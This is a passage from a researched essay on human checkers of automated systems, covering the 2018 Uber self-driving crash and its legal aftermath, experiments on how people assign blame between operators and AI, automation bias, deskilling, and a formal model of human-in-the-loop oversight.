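Uber's self-driving division had no safety manager and no formal safety plan. Days before the crash, Robbie Miller, a manager in the division, emailed executives and lawyers a safety warning, Fortune (2018) reports. He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage", although according to company records, another vehicle had hit the Uber in 33 of the 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving a car in self-driving mode. Miller also wrote that the unit needed to build a culture "rooted in safety", and the NTSB reached much the same conclusion 20 months later.

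### One cause and several contributing factors

The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the driving software because she was distracted by her phone. It listed three of Uber's failings as contributing factors: poor risk assessment, ineffective oversight of operators, and a lack of adequate measures against automation complacency, the decline in attention that comes with watching a system that rarely fails. It traced all three to an "inadequate safety culture". The other contributing factors were Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing.

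On its own, the first line of this finding makes the crash seem mainly Vasquez's doing, but the NTSB's chairman, Robert Sumwalt, called the collision "the last link of a long chain of actions and decisions" by an organisation that had not put safety first, according to ISHN.

Marc Green argues in *Death By Uber 4* that the finding contradicts the NTSB's own analysis. If routine laps inevitably wear down a driver's vigilance, he says, it makes no sense to name the driver as the cause and Uber as only a contributor. He is right that the order matters, even though the NTSB says it doesn't assign fault or blame. But "inevitably" is too strong here. Even if an operator's mind is bound to wander by the seventy-fourth lap, putting on a television show is a choice. Uber could have predicted that some of its operators would make that choice, since it had already caught 18 people using their phones.

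### From negligent homicide to probation

Prosecutors in Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had a potential conflict of interest, so neighbouring Yavapai County reviewed the case against Uber. In March 2019 its prosecutors wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". They recommended expert analysis of the video to establish what Vasquez would or should have seen. Their decision, which came eight months before the NTSB finished its report, did not rule out charges against individual managers. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, told Wamsley that the letter "doesn't exonerate Uber". Herzberg's family had already settled with the company.

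By mid-September 2020, prosecutors had charged Vasquez with negligent homicide, and Streetsblog USA (2020) was asking whether Uber should be "off the hook". The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. On 28 July 2023, more than five years after the crash, Vasquez pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment. The judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (NHPR, *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment*, 2023). She also had to pay restitution to the victims, including insurance companies, according to Armstrong & Getty's *Backup Driver Of Self-Driving Uber Pleads Guilty In Pedestrian Death Case* (2023).

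Announcing the plea deal, Maricopa County Attorney Rachel Mitchell said that "getting behind the wheel of a car is a serious responsibility", whatever technology the driver has. Mitchell thus treated Vasquez as an ordinary driver rather than as an employee whose job was to supervise an unfinished self-driving car. Because Vasquez pleaded guilty, no jury had to decide how much that difference mattered.

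### Why her and not the company?

Yavapai County did not explain the conclusion it announced, so any answer is partly a guess. One likely reason is that Arizona had rules for drivers and almost none for companies testing self-driving cars. State law requires drivers to take due care to avoid hitting pedestrians and forbids them to watch video at the wheel. Uber switched off Volvo's emergency braking, but this broke no federal safety standard because none required a car to have it. Arizona did not make companies apply for permission to test or submit a plan for keeping operators attentive.

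Because Vasquez was in the car, Uber did not have to give Arizona a written statement that, among other things, its cars could reach a safe state on their own if the software failed. An order that the governor had signed 17 days before the crash required the statement only from companies testing cars with nobody inside. The exemption probably made no difference to Herzberg, since the state had no process for verifying the statements, but it closely resembles the legal loophole that Wagner described.

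The evidence was also easier to use against Vasquez than against Uber. Video showed her failure, and her streaming records supported it. Uber's failure was spread across separate decisions about the software, the Volvo brakes, the second operator and the supervision of staff. Most of these decisions had a plausible technical or business reason, and different people may have made them, which makes this an example of the problem of many hands.

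Vasquez does not neatly fit Elish's idea of a moral crumple zone because, unlike the operators at Three Mile Island, she had a clear view and a working brake. Blaming her is reasonable, but criminally punishing only her is harder to defend, because Uber had made such a lapse more likely and removed the safeguards that might have caught it. Uber did face some consequences. It paid a settlement, lost permission to test in Arizona and closed its Tempe operation, laying off Vasquez.

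Even so, one prosecution can't show that putting a person in the car protected Uber, because prosecutors might have found no basis for charging the company even if the car had been empty. The case is also a poor guide to what happens to a checker who follows every rule and still misses an error, because Vasquez was breaking one of the most important rules of her job.

When Uber resumed testing in December 2018, it again put two people in each car and limited them to four hours in the driver's seat per shift. It also installed a camera system that chimes when the person in that seat looks away from the road for several seconds, and sends a report to a supervisor. That system would have detected Vasquez looking down for 26.5 seconds straight on her first loop that night, about 23 minutes before the crash, on the same stretch of road where the car later hit Herzberg.

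## Whom do people blame when a system and its checker both fail?

No jury ever divided the blame for Herzberg's death between Vasquez and Uber, but researchers have put similar questions to members of the public using vignettes, short invented stories in which a system, a person or both go wrong. The researchers change one detail at a time to see how each change affects the blame people assign.

People in these experiments usually blame the human more than the machine. It is much less clear that they blame a checker more than someone who made the same mistake without a machine, and in some experiments they blame the checker less.

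### The driver who takes over

Avery, in *Fumble! Anti-Human Bias in the Wake of Socio-Technical System Failures*, asked 30 Americans eligible for jury service about crashes involving a partly self-driving car. Before every crash, the AI had signalled the driver to take over. Participants read 16 versions, which varied in how much practice the driver had, how difficult the conditions were and how long the driver had been in control. They rated fault on a scale from 0 (definitely the human driver) to 100 (definitely the AI), with 50 meaning both equally.

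The average answer was 12.5. No version averaged more than 28, although many strongly suggested that the AI and its handover were to blame. Avery calls this *fumble bias*, the tendency to put most of the blame on whoever receives control from a machine, even when the handover left that person badly placed to succeed.

Asking about the people behind the AI instead of the AI itself made almost no difference to the ratings. Avery tested this in case participants had thought it was silly to blame software and would rather have blamed its makers. She showed the same crashes to two more groups of 30, replacing "the AI" on the scale with its developers for one group and the company that created it for the other. The averages were 12.5 for the developers and 15.4 for the company. Another 35 people answered separate questions about fault, cause, blame and legal liability, and gave much the same answer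 to all of them.

The samples are small, but the effect is so large that chance is unlikely to explain it. A better objection is that some of these drivers deserved the blame. In some versions the driver had been in control for half an hour or more, which amounts to ordinary driving. But people also blamed drivers who had only moments to react, and "bias" seems like the right word in those cases.

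### The judge who follows a recommendation

People might blame whoever takes over last, even when that person takes over from another person. Avery tested this with a story about bail. A court uses an AI to recommend bail. Judges must review each case and have the final say, but they almost never depart from the recommendation. The AI rates a 26-year-old Black man charged with assault and battery as high risk and recommends $40,000, when $5,000 would have been more usual. The judge follows the recommendation. The man can't pay and spends a long time in jail before the case against him collapses. Researchers auditing the court later conclude that the decision may have been racially biased.

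Sixty-five people read this story, and another 65 read the same story with a human expert in place of the AI. The average rating was 37.6 with the AI and 46.8 with the human expert, on the same kind of scale, where lower numbers mean more blame for the judge. The rating with the human expert did not differ significantly from an even split, so handing over is not enough to shift the blame, at least in this story. Avery ran no human-to-human version of the car crash, so we don't know how much of that far larger effect depends on the other party being a machine.

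A mark nearer the judge on this scale could mean that people blame the judge more, or only that they blame an AI less than they would blame a human expert. Avery's explanation suggests the latter. Participants rated how much of the moral capacity required for the task each party had, and the judge scored 63 out of 100, the human expert 50 and the AI 18. Parties rated higher tended to get more of the fault. Avery thinks people look for someone who could have acted wrongly in a moral sense, and the nearest such person is the operator.

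This differs from Elish's idea that blaming the operator protects the technology. As Avery points out, strangers taking an online survey have no reason to protect it. But the correlation between moral capacity and fault was weak, and it can't show that one causes the other.

In a further test with 80 people, half also read about research showing that handovers put the recipient at a disadvantage. Their average was 49.4, compared with 38.3 for the others, so the judge's extra share of the fault disappeared. However, they had read a plain statement that handovers set people up to fail, which comes close to telling them whom to excuse. Their opinions also varied more, and Avery suggests that some of them may have blamed the judge more after learning that people in the judge's position tend to do badly.

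### Two drivers, two mistakes

In May 2016 a Tesla on Autopilot crashed into a truck, killing the driver. Tesla said that neither the driver nor Autopilot had noticed the truck's white side against a bright sky. Rumours soon spread that the driver had been watching a Harry Potter film, but these later proved unfounded. Awad et al. (2020) wanted to know whether the focus on the driver was a fluke or reflected how people generally assign blame.

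In the experiments, participants assigned blame for crashes in which a car killed a pedestrian. Most of the cars had a main driver and a monitor who could intervene, and either role could go to a human or a machine. When the main driver was driving correctly and the monitor swerved into the pedestrian, participants put most of the blame on the monitor, whether it was a human or a machine. When the main driver headed for the pedestrian and the monitor failed to step in, both had made a mistake, and participants blamed the human more than the machine. In the first study, with 786 people, the difference was 17 points on a 100-point scale.

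Participants also blamed the machine less when a human was monitoring it, which comes close to directly demonstrating a moral shield. A machine that was the main driver received a blame rating of 57 when a human monitored it and 68 when a second machine did, even though it had done the same thing in both cases. Participants rated either the car or the company that designed it, and the researchers combined these ratings, so the 11-point difference applies to the car and its maker together.

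In *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents*, an earlier version of the paper, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2018) report that participants rated the human and the machine as equally competent. This is evidence against the idea that participants excused the machine because they expected less of it, as people sometimes do with someone who wasn't up to a task.

The gap in blame between human and machine was much smaller in later studies. It was 11 points when participants read realistic newspaper articles about the crash, and only 2.6 points when 2,000 people chosen to represent the US population read such articles. The 2.6-point gap is still unlikely to be due to chance, and 33 of 40 demographic groups showed a gap in the same direction. The representative sample was the best of the five, so the effect among Americans in general is probably real but small.

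### The nurse, the IT staff and the board

Scenarios about cars don't include an IT department, and they usually don't include the driver's employer. The 2026 conference paper *In the loop, out of sync* uses a setting closer to most checkers' work. In its scenario, a hospital's AI system misjudges how urgently a patient needs care, and the patient dies a preventable death. Participants rated the responsibility of the system, the nurse operating it, the IT staff who designed it and the board that commissioned it.

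In the first experiment, with 260 people, the nurse was in the loop (had to approve the system's decisions), on the loop (only monitored them) or out of the loop. Ratings were almost the same for the first two roles. Lawyers and regulators care a lot about the distinction between them, and a nurse who only monitors may have less chance to catch an error, but participants didn't seem to take this into account.

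Leaving the nurse out of the loop altogether mattered much more. It changed the nurse's rating by a very large amount, more than 1.39 standard deviations, and the ratings of the IT staff and the board by more than 0.73. This suggests that responsibility moved from the nurse to the people behind the system. If so, putting the nurse back in would protect the board, as the moral shield argument predicts. The system's rating stayed the same throughout.

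The second experiment, with 520 people, also varied how well the hospital had set the system up. It used two conditions that the philosophers Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven proposed in 2018 for meaningful human control. The system must reliably respond to the reasons that the relevant people consider morally decisive (*tracking*), and its behaviour must be traceable to at least one person who understands what it can do, where it fails and what its effects are likely to be (*tracing*).

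Participants held the IT staff and the board more responsible when the system failed these conditions. The effect was modest, accounting for about 2% of the variation in ratings for the IT staff and 3% for the board. Ratings for the nurse showed no detectable effect. People can blame the board more without blaming the nurse any less, so a hospital could give nurses a badly designed system and they would get about as much blame as if it were a good one.

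### The radiologist who overrules a correct AI

A system can also be right when its checker is wrong. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment by Michael Bernstein and colleagues in which more than 1,300 people acted as jurors. In one of the experiment's two cases, a radiologist misses bleeding in a stroke patient's brain and the patient sues.

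In a follow-up published in March 2026, 282 mock jurors considered a similar case. A doctor has ordered the scan because the patient may need a blood thinner that would make any bleeding worse, as AJMC (2026) explains. The AI correctly flags a bleed and the radiologist disagrees. In one version the radiologist looks at the scan once, after the AI has flagged it. In the other, the radiologist reads it before seeing the AI's result and then again afterwards. The figures in the table for these two versions come from AuntMinnie's *Can AI reduce malpractice risk for radiologists?*

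| What happened | Jurors siding with the patient |
|---|---|
| There was no AI | 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its all-clears were wrong | about 33% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan once | 75% |
| The AI found the bleed, and the radiologist read the scan twice | 53% |

People blamed the radiologist much more for missing a bleed that the AI had found than for missing one while working alone. When the AI missed it too, they blamed the radiologist slightly less than when there was no AI, but with roughly 260 people per version, the six-point difference could easily be chance.

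One reason for the penalty may be hindsight. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* quotes Leonard Berlin, who wrote in the 1990s that once someone points out an abnormality, jurors can see it for themselves and struggle to excuse a trained radiologist for missing it. An AI's flag makes the miss even harder to excuse, because it proves that the abnormality was detectable at the time. *Radiologist burnout* reports that some institutions keep permanent records of AI findings on the images, so this proof may also last.

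Bernstein instead proposes that people imagine AI gets everything right, so telling them its error rate makes them more sympathetic to a doctor who contradicts it. This is plausible, but it doesn't explain the 33% in the table, because that radiologist agreed with the AI. Jurors in that case may have thought it was reasonable to trust an AI's all-clear if its all-clears were rarely wrong.

The second reading cut the share of jurors siding with the patient by 22 percentage points, even though the radiologist reached the same wrong conclusion both times. Jurors seem to have wanted evidence of an independent opinion. AuntMinnie describes them as punishing doctors who seemed to rubber-stamp the AI's finding, but this radiologist had rejected it. AJMC notes that it's unknown whether a second reading would help when the AI also misses the abnormality.

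### The doctor who agrees

In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) examined how safe it is to follow an AI that turns out to be wrong, drawing on responses from 1,202 American adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German physicians. They included physicians because German courts rely heavily on court-appointed medical experts, while American courts leave the decision to lay jurors.

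In their vignette, an AI recommends either the standard dose of chemotherapy or an unusual one for a woman with ovarian cancer. Her doctor accepts or rejects the advice, and the treatment harms her in every version. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was, from 1 to 7. These were the Americans' averages:

| Dose the patient received | The AI had recommended it | The AI had recommended the other dose |
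|---|---|---|
| Standard | 5.45 | 5.03 |
| Unusual | 5.16 | 4.74 |

The AI's support raised the doctor's reasonableness rating by about 0.4 points for either dose. Giving the standard dose instead of the unusual one had a similar effect, about 0.3 points. German physicians also rated the unusual dose as more reasonable when the AI had recommended it, but German laypeople rated it almost the same either way.

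The American results match those of an earlier experiment with 2,000 adults, reported in *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021). One weakness of the newer experiment is that the researchers excluded nearly half of the American participants because they failed attention checks or didn't finish.

In both medical settings, the AI works like a second opinion. Doctors are partly protected from blame if they agreed with it and have to justify their decision more if they disagreed. This gives checkers a reason to go along with a system even when they doubt it.

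### When people blame the checker less

*The Algorithm Let Them Do It; The Algorithm Helped Them Do It?* (2022), a study by MIT researchers, described biased decisions in courts, hiring, admissions and healthcare. Participants held the human decision-maker less responsible when an AI had contributed. Advice from a human reduced perceived responsibility by about the same amount, even though participants expected the algorithm to be less accurate. MIT's summary doesn't give the size of the effect.

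This is the opposite of a moral crumple zone. It is consistent with a manager or employee blaming the computer, and it counts against the claim that people who check a machine are always blamed more than people who decide alone.

People can also blame the organisation. In September 2026 TRADESAFE, which sells workplace safety equipment, surveyed 514 US workers in fields such as manufacturing, construction and warehousing. *Does anyone answer for AI errors in safety procedures?* (Tilo, 2026) reports that the workers considered a safety procedure containing a mistake. Depending on the version, a person had written the procedure, an AI had drafted it and someone had reviewed it, or an AI had drafted it without any review.

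When the unreviewed draft led to a serious injury, 28% blamed company leadership, another 28% blamed the safety department, and only 9% blamed the employee who had handled the document. In the car crashes, by contrast, nearly all the fault went to the individual.

But part of the survey supports the moral shield argument. The combined share blaming leadership or the safety department was 56% for the unreviewed AI draft, 49% for the human-written procedure and 39% for the AI draft that someone had reviewed. Adding a reviewer therefore reduced that share by 17 percentage points. The reviewer may have received most of that blame instead, but these figures don't prove it.

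Counting the safety department as management is also odd, since checking procedures is often its job. TRADESAFE's vice president, Herbert Post, recommends that a named person sign off each document and answer for it. This may well make the documents safer, but it would also make that person a checker who can be blamed for mistakes.

Opinions also vary inside organisations. *Who's to Blame if AI Fails at Work?* (Bramwell, 2026) reports that managers in a Wharton study said it was unclear who should answer for AI failures. Other studies, described in *Who gets blamed when AI goes wrong?* (Gaetano, 2026), disagree about whether people blame the chief technology officer, the vendor or the board. In a European Society of Radiology survey cited in *Radiologist burnout*, 41% of respondents expected the radiologist to bear legal responsibility for an AI's bad outcome, while another 41% favoured sharing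 it with the manufacturer.

### Why do the results differ?

Much of the apparent conflict arises because the experiments compare different things. Avery and Awad and Levine compare the human with the machine, while the MIT researchers compare a human who had an AI's input with one who didn't. A judge who adopts an AI's biased recommendation could therefore get more blame than the AI but less than a judge who reached the same decision alone.

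The findings still differ in that the MIT participants treated AI advice like human advice and Avery's participants didn't. The relative scale may also explain this difference. If people blame an AI less than they would blame a human expert, the judge's share of the fault is larger even if they blame the judge no more.

Blame probably depends most on whether the human agreed with the system, as the radiology and cancer experiments both suggest. Checkers who wrongly override a system seem to face more blame than if they had worked alone, but those who wrongly approve its output may face less. Step 5 of the five-step argument about checkers therefore holds better for some errors than for others.

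The experiments with two drivers give little support to the idea that people blame whoever had the last chance to prevent the harm, although that idea would explain Avery's car crashes. When both drivers made a mistake, the human got more blame than the machine, whether the human was driving or monitoring. Being the monitor slightly lowered a driver's blame in some of the five studies, slightly raised it in one and made no clear difference in the others. In the hospital, blame depended on whether the nurse was involved at all.

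The experiments also differ in whether participants could blame an organisation, and which one. Avery let participants blame the company that created the AI, but they still blamed the driver, who was not described as the company's employee. In the hospital and safety-procedure experiments, the organisation had brought the system into its own workplace and employed the person using it. People may find it easier to blame a deployer like this than a distant developer. None of these experiments tests this directly, but it matters a lot for checkers because most of them have an employer.

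Avery's participants put far more of the fault on the driver (12.5 on the scale) than on the judge (37.6). People may judge an accident differently from a biased choice. In the bail case, the AI and the judge made the same mistake and the AI's recommendation was on record, whereas in the crash the AI had already stopped driving. People may also suspect that the algorithm was the source of the bias and that the judge passed it on. The two scenarios differ in too many ways to tell which of these factors mattered.

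### Vignettes are not verdicts

If 75% of people side with a patient in a survey, a radiologist wouldn't necessarily lose 75% of such cases, because real jurors hear evidence from both sides and have to decide together. Avery notes that research on how group discussion changes jurors' views is inconsistent, but that discussion sometimes pushes people towards more extreme positions, which would make things worse for the human operator.

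Participants also know that nobody was hurt. Awad and Levine think this may matter less than it seems, because the studies that find large gaps between hypothetical and real situations are mostly about people's own actions, not their judgments of others. They worry more that vignettes leave out things that shape people's views of a real crash, such as the upsetting details in news reports, the commentary people read and what community leaders say.

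Even so, these opinions can affect cases that never reach a jury. Avery points out that defence lawyers and insurers base their settlement offers partly on what they expect jurors to think. Jurors' expected views can also affect what companies build. Before the 1960s, people blamed car crashes on driver error, and manufacturers largely escaped liability when occupants got hurt. Awad and Levine say regulation had to force manufacturers to design cars that protect people in a crash, and they worry that juries will likewise fail to hold the makers of automated cars liable.

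Most checkers will never face a jury, though. If a bank employee or benefits clerk approves a wrong decision, a manager will probably decide whether to blame them, and that manager may have helped choose the software. The participants in the experiments here were mostly strangers with nothing at stake.

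## Can checkers prevent the errors they answer for?

A manager may blame a clerk for missing an error that the clerk could not have caught. In "Ironies of automation" (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that automating the routine part of a job leaves a person to supervise the machine and step in when it fails, but takes away the experience they need to step in well. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) lists her paper among the works showing how automation erodes people's ability to catch what machines miss.

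Besides losing practice, checkers stop paying attention, defer to the system, and often have nothing to compare its output with.

### A system that is usually right

*Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) notes that people watching for a rare signal miss it more often as the signal becomes rarer and the watch gets longer. The hypothetical clerk, who signs 200 benefit decisions a day, comes across a wrong one about every two hours.

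Paying less attention to a reliable system can be sensible, because checking takes time and usually finds no errors. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, who said they checked less when the stakes were low, when they were in a hurry, or when the AI had been doing well. "Once I know it is doing a good job, then I become mindless," one said. But a checker can't tell from a system's good record whether it got the current file wrong.

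The researchers then asked 36 people with at least basic Python skills to complete six programming tasks each, using an AI agent that wrote the code. The code was correct in two tasks, had a defect that made the automatic tests fail in two, and had a silent defect in the other two, which passed the tests but broke one of the written requirements. Participants knew that the tests covered only basic functions. They could read the code, run it on their own examples, edit it and question the agent.

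They fixed 28 of the 71 silent defects for which the researchers had results. In 79% of the cases where they missed a defect, they rated their confidence that the code was fine at 4 or 5 out of 5.

Seeing a failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task with failed tests, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 cases came from six people, so the true difference could be much smaller.

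The agent's first attempt was wrong in four of every six tasks, so rarity can't be the main reason participants missed defects. Beginners caught 17% of silent defects and advanced programmers caught 57%, but experience with AI agents didn't help. Participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed a silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time presumably went on the repair, but the comparison is still worrying for a clerk who has 2.4 minutes per case.

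Participants caught 28% of silent defects in their first three solutions. After seeing how those solutions had done, they caught 51% in the other three. The rise is encouraging, but practice may explain some of it, and many checkers never get such feedback.

### Following bad advice

Automation bias is the tendency to follow a system's output even when other information contradicts it. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) divides the resulting errors into errors of commission, where people follow wrong advice, and errors of omission, where they miss a problem because the system didn't flag it. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) describes how researchers can separate the bias from ignorance by counting how often wrong advice makes someone abandon an initially correct judgment.

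People checking an AI's suggestions can become much less accurate when those suggestions are wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

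These figures exaggerate the harm of wrong advice because they compare it with right advice rather than with no advice. But wrong advice can still be worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated diagnosis study of 223 health professionals in which wrong advice lowered accuracy significantly below the baseline.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an experiment with 2,784 people, in which participants were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes if doing so took extra work or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Stuck on Suggestions* reports mixed evidence on time pressure, so giving the clerk more time might not be enough.

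Checkers can also miss a pattern of bad advice. The EU Policy Lab (2025) reports an experiment in which human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with an AI's help. They were just as likely to follow a discriminatory AI as one designed to be fair.

One remedy is to make people decide before they see the system's answer. In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) had people judge defendants in a simulated court and found that wrong advice distorted their judgments, particularly if they saw it before deciding. But a clerk who decides every claim before looking at the software's decision does as much work as before the software was introduced, so the office saves nothing by using it.

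Explaining the output may be an easier remedy, but it can make people rely on a system too much. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce this over-reliance when checking the answer is easier than working it out alone. An explanation that points to a particular payslip might therefore help the clerk, while a list of the model's most important variables might just make the decision look well founded.

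### Do people lose the skill?

The evidence on Bainbridge's concern is mixed. *Augmentation or erosion?* reports a study by Budzyń and colleagues of colonoscopies performed without AI. Doctors found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4% of these colonoscopies before AI was introduced and 22.4% afterwards.

A newer Norwegian trial found no such loss. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after they used software that highlights possible polyps. These are the shares in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm:

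| Doctors | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Less experienced (7) | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Experienced (6) | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

After the researchers adjusted for differences between patients, the only significant change was that the less experienced doctors improved while they had the software. Once they lost it, they performed about as well as they had before they got it.

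The trial included too few doctors to rule out a moderate loss of skill, and three of the less experienced ones did 25 or fewer colonoscopies in the final phase. But it shows that skill doesn't necessarily collapse as soon as people get help. These doctors also kept doing the whole examination themselves, so they lost less practice than a clerk who no longer decides any claims from scratch.

### More uptake, less accuracy

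Even an alert, skilled checker needs some reason to think an output is wrong. *Putting a human in the loop* (Sele and Chugunova, 2024) reports an experiment in which the checker had no more information than the system.

The participants were 292 people in Switzerland, about half of them students at the university ETH Zurich. Each predicted the percentile ranks of 20 American high school students in a national maths test, using profiles that gave nine details about each student, such as family background and favourite subject. Participants could earn up to 15 Swiss francs for accuracy.

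Before each block of five students, participants chose whether to get estimates from a statistical model or from another person. They knew that both sources were off by 15 to 20 percentiles on average. The researchers had picked human estimates that were always within two percentiles of the model's. For 108 participants, the estimate automatically became their answer, while the other 184 could change it.

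People who couldn't change the model's estimates chose to use the model 66% of the time. Being able to change them raised this by 7 percentage points, but it also increased the average error from 17.4 percentiles to 18.0. Participants who could make changes were still more confident in their answers, at 48 out of 100 compared with 41.

These people did more than approve the estimates they were given, changing 63% of them. But they adjusted only 60% of the worst quarter, which were off by at least 26 percentiles, compared with 64% of the rest. When they adjusted one of the worst estimates, they also moved it by less, 9.6 percentiles on average compared with 11.3 for the rest. They were equally likely to adjust the model's estimates and the human ones, but made slightly smaller changes to the model's, which is weak evidence of automation bias.

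Sele and Chugunova conclude that human monitors failed to act as an "emergency brake". That judgment is a little harsh. A student's score that is 26 percentiles away from the estimate would probably surprise anyone who had seen only the profile, so nothing on the screen revealed the error. The loss of accuracy was also small, and the participants were amateurs who got no feedback on their performance.

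Still, many checkers have no more information than these participants did, and some have less. The increase in uptake also matters for the moral shield argument. If it occurs in organisations too, adding a checker could make a system easier to introduce without improving its decisions.

### Checkers who do add something

The best field evidence comes from bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic US city. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studied 62 judges and 37,855 cases from 2016 to 2020. An algorithm scored each defendant's risk of missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime, then recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of its recommendations, including more than half of those to detain.

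It is hard to tell whether these overrides helped, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigns cases to judges more or less at random, so the researchers could estimate this from differences between the judges. They then compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, so that a judge wouldn't look worse just for being lenient.

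On average, overrides raised the misconduct rate by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the algorithm would have done alone, and the rest did better. Nearly 70% of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

The better judges were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but both groups had similar years of experience, so seniority doesn't explain the difference. Nor does special access, since the judges generally made up their minds before the hearing, using a written report that contained facts the algorithm ignored.

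The better judges seem to have known which of these facts mattered. In a survey, they gave more importance to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the weaker judges gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also overreacted to striking events, detaining more low-risk defendants when they had just heard a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

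Ten percent of the 62 judges is only about six people, and *Man and machine* (2026), a review of AI in judicial decisions, treats the explanation for their success as suggestive. But people also used information that the system lacked in breast screening. *Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* (2026) describes a trial in which AI flagged 1,345 cases for additional review by senior readers, who called back 55 women and found 11 cancers.

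The readers dismissed over half the flags after looking at the woman's earlier mammograms, which the AI couldn't use. They read about 90% of the flagged cases at least as fast as a routine mammogram, which takes 59 seconds to read on average. So a quick check can be good if the checker is an expert who knows where to look.

But even expert checkers overrule a system when it is right. In *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening*, Warren, Venton and colleagues (2026) replaced one of the two people who normally read each scan with AI, and had 22 readers settle 8,732 cases that needed a further opinion. The readers rejected many of the AI's false alarms, but they also overruled it on some cancers that doctors found only later, between screenings or at the next one.

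### What is the human able to change?

A checker who spots an error may still be unable to do much about it. *Formalising Human-in-the-Loop* (Chiodo, Müller and colleagues, 2025) makes this precise using computability theory, the mathematical study of what programs can compute. It treats the system as an *oracle machine*, a program that can pause, ask an outside source (the oracle) a question, and continue with the answer. Here the oracle is a person, who may well be wrong.

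Their central idea is the *real query*, a question whose answer affects which outputs are still possible. If a bank's software asks an employee to confirm a dozen details but issues the same refusal whatever the employee types, it has made no real queries. Being able to stop the program doesn't count as one. Counting real queries gives three set-ups, which they illustrate with a car's route planner:

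| Set-up | Real queries | What the human can change | Route planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trivial monitoring | none | only whether the process continues | offers one route to accept or reject |
| Endpoint action | one, at the very end | the final result | offers several routes to choose from |
| Involved interaction | more than one, with no fixed limit | the steps along the way as well as the result | works with the driver on when to travel, what kind of route to take and where to stop |

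In mathematical terms, trivial monitoring is a *total function*, because the machine's output doesn't depend on the human. Endpoint action is a *many-one reduction*, in which the machine turns the whole problem into one question for the human and outputs the answer. Involved interaction is a *Turing reduction*, in which the machine can query the human repeatedly and use each answer in what it does next.

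A clerk who could only hold a decision back would be doing trivial monitoring. Turning a refusal into an approval is an endpoint action. Involved interaction would require the software to prompt for more information, such as whether seasonal work explained the gaps in a claimant's payslips, then recalculate and perhaps prompt for something else.

Chiodo and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematics does not account for human limits. In principle, a planner could replace 20 yes-or-no questions with a single final list of every combination of answers, but the driver would have to choose from more than a million options.

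They prefer involved interaction because it gives the human the most influence and reveals more of how the system reaches its result. This is reasonable, but people with that influence can still miss errors. The participants who worked with the coding agent could question it and test and edit its code as often as they liked, and they missed 43 of 71 silent defects.

Chiodo and colleagues also list ways in which such arrangements fail, in five categories:

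- **machine:** unexpected inputs or outputs, biased or wrong outputs, or a system that changes itself in harmful ways
- **process and workflow:** too little power, independence, time or support for the human, late notifications, or unrealistic expectations
- **interface:** incomprehensible or incomplete outputs, a confusing display, or insufficient training
- **human:** cognitive bias, automation bias, fatigue, stress or overload, conflicting intentions, or lack of courage
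- **outside circumstances:** unreasonable laws or social expectations, or inappropriate workplace requirements

Most of these failures are outside the checker's control, and even fatigue and overload often depend on how the employer organises the work. The researchers drew the list from ethics consultations with start-ups between 2020 and 2022, which they then compared with the literature. The list is therefore useful for finding weak points but doesn't show how common each failure is.

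The likely failures depend on the human's role. Under trivial monitoring, the human is passive, which encourages fatigue and automation bias, and people may not dare to halt the process. Endpoint action depends on a single decision, which a poor display or a short deadline can ruin. Long interactions can tire people out, and many small exchanges can give a false impression of careful scrutiny.

Involving the human more also makes it harder to tell whose contribution caused an error, because the person and the machine pass work back and forth. When the person makes only one decision at the end, their part is easy to identify, even if they understood very little of what came before. Chiodo and colleagues call this trade-off between explainability and responsibility unavoidable. "Unavoidable" seems too strong, because a record of the exchange might show that one false answer led to the error.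 But the trade-off helps explain why people so easily blame someone who only signs at the end.

### Ten good decisions reversed

Like the bail judges, the clerk can make things worse by overriding the software. Suppose that, besides catching two of the software's four errors a day, the clerk reverses 5% of its 196 correct decisions, or about ten:

| | Software was right | Software was wrong |
|---|---|---|
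| Clerk signs | 186 correct decisions | 2 errors |
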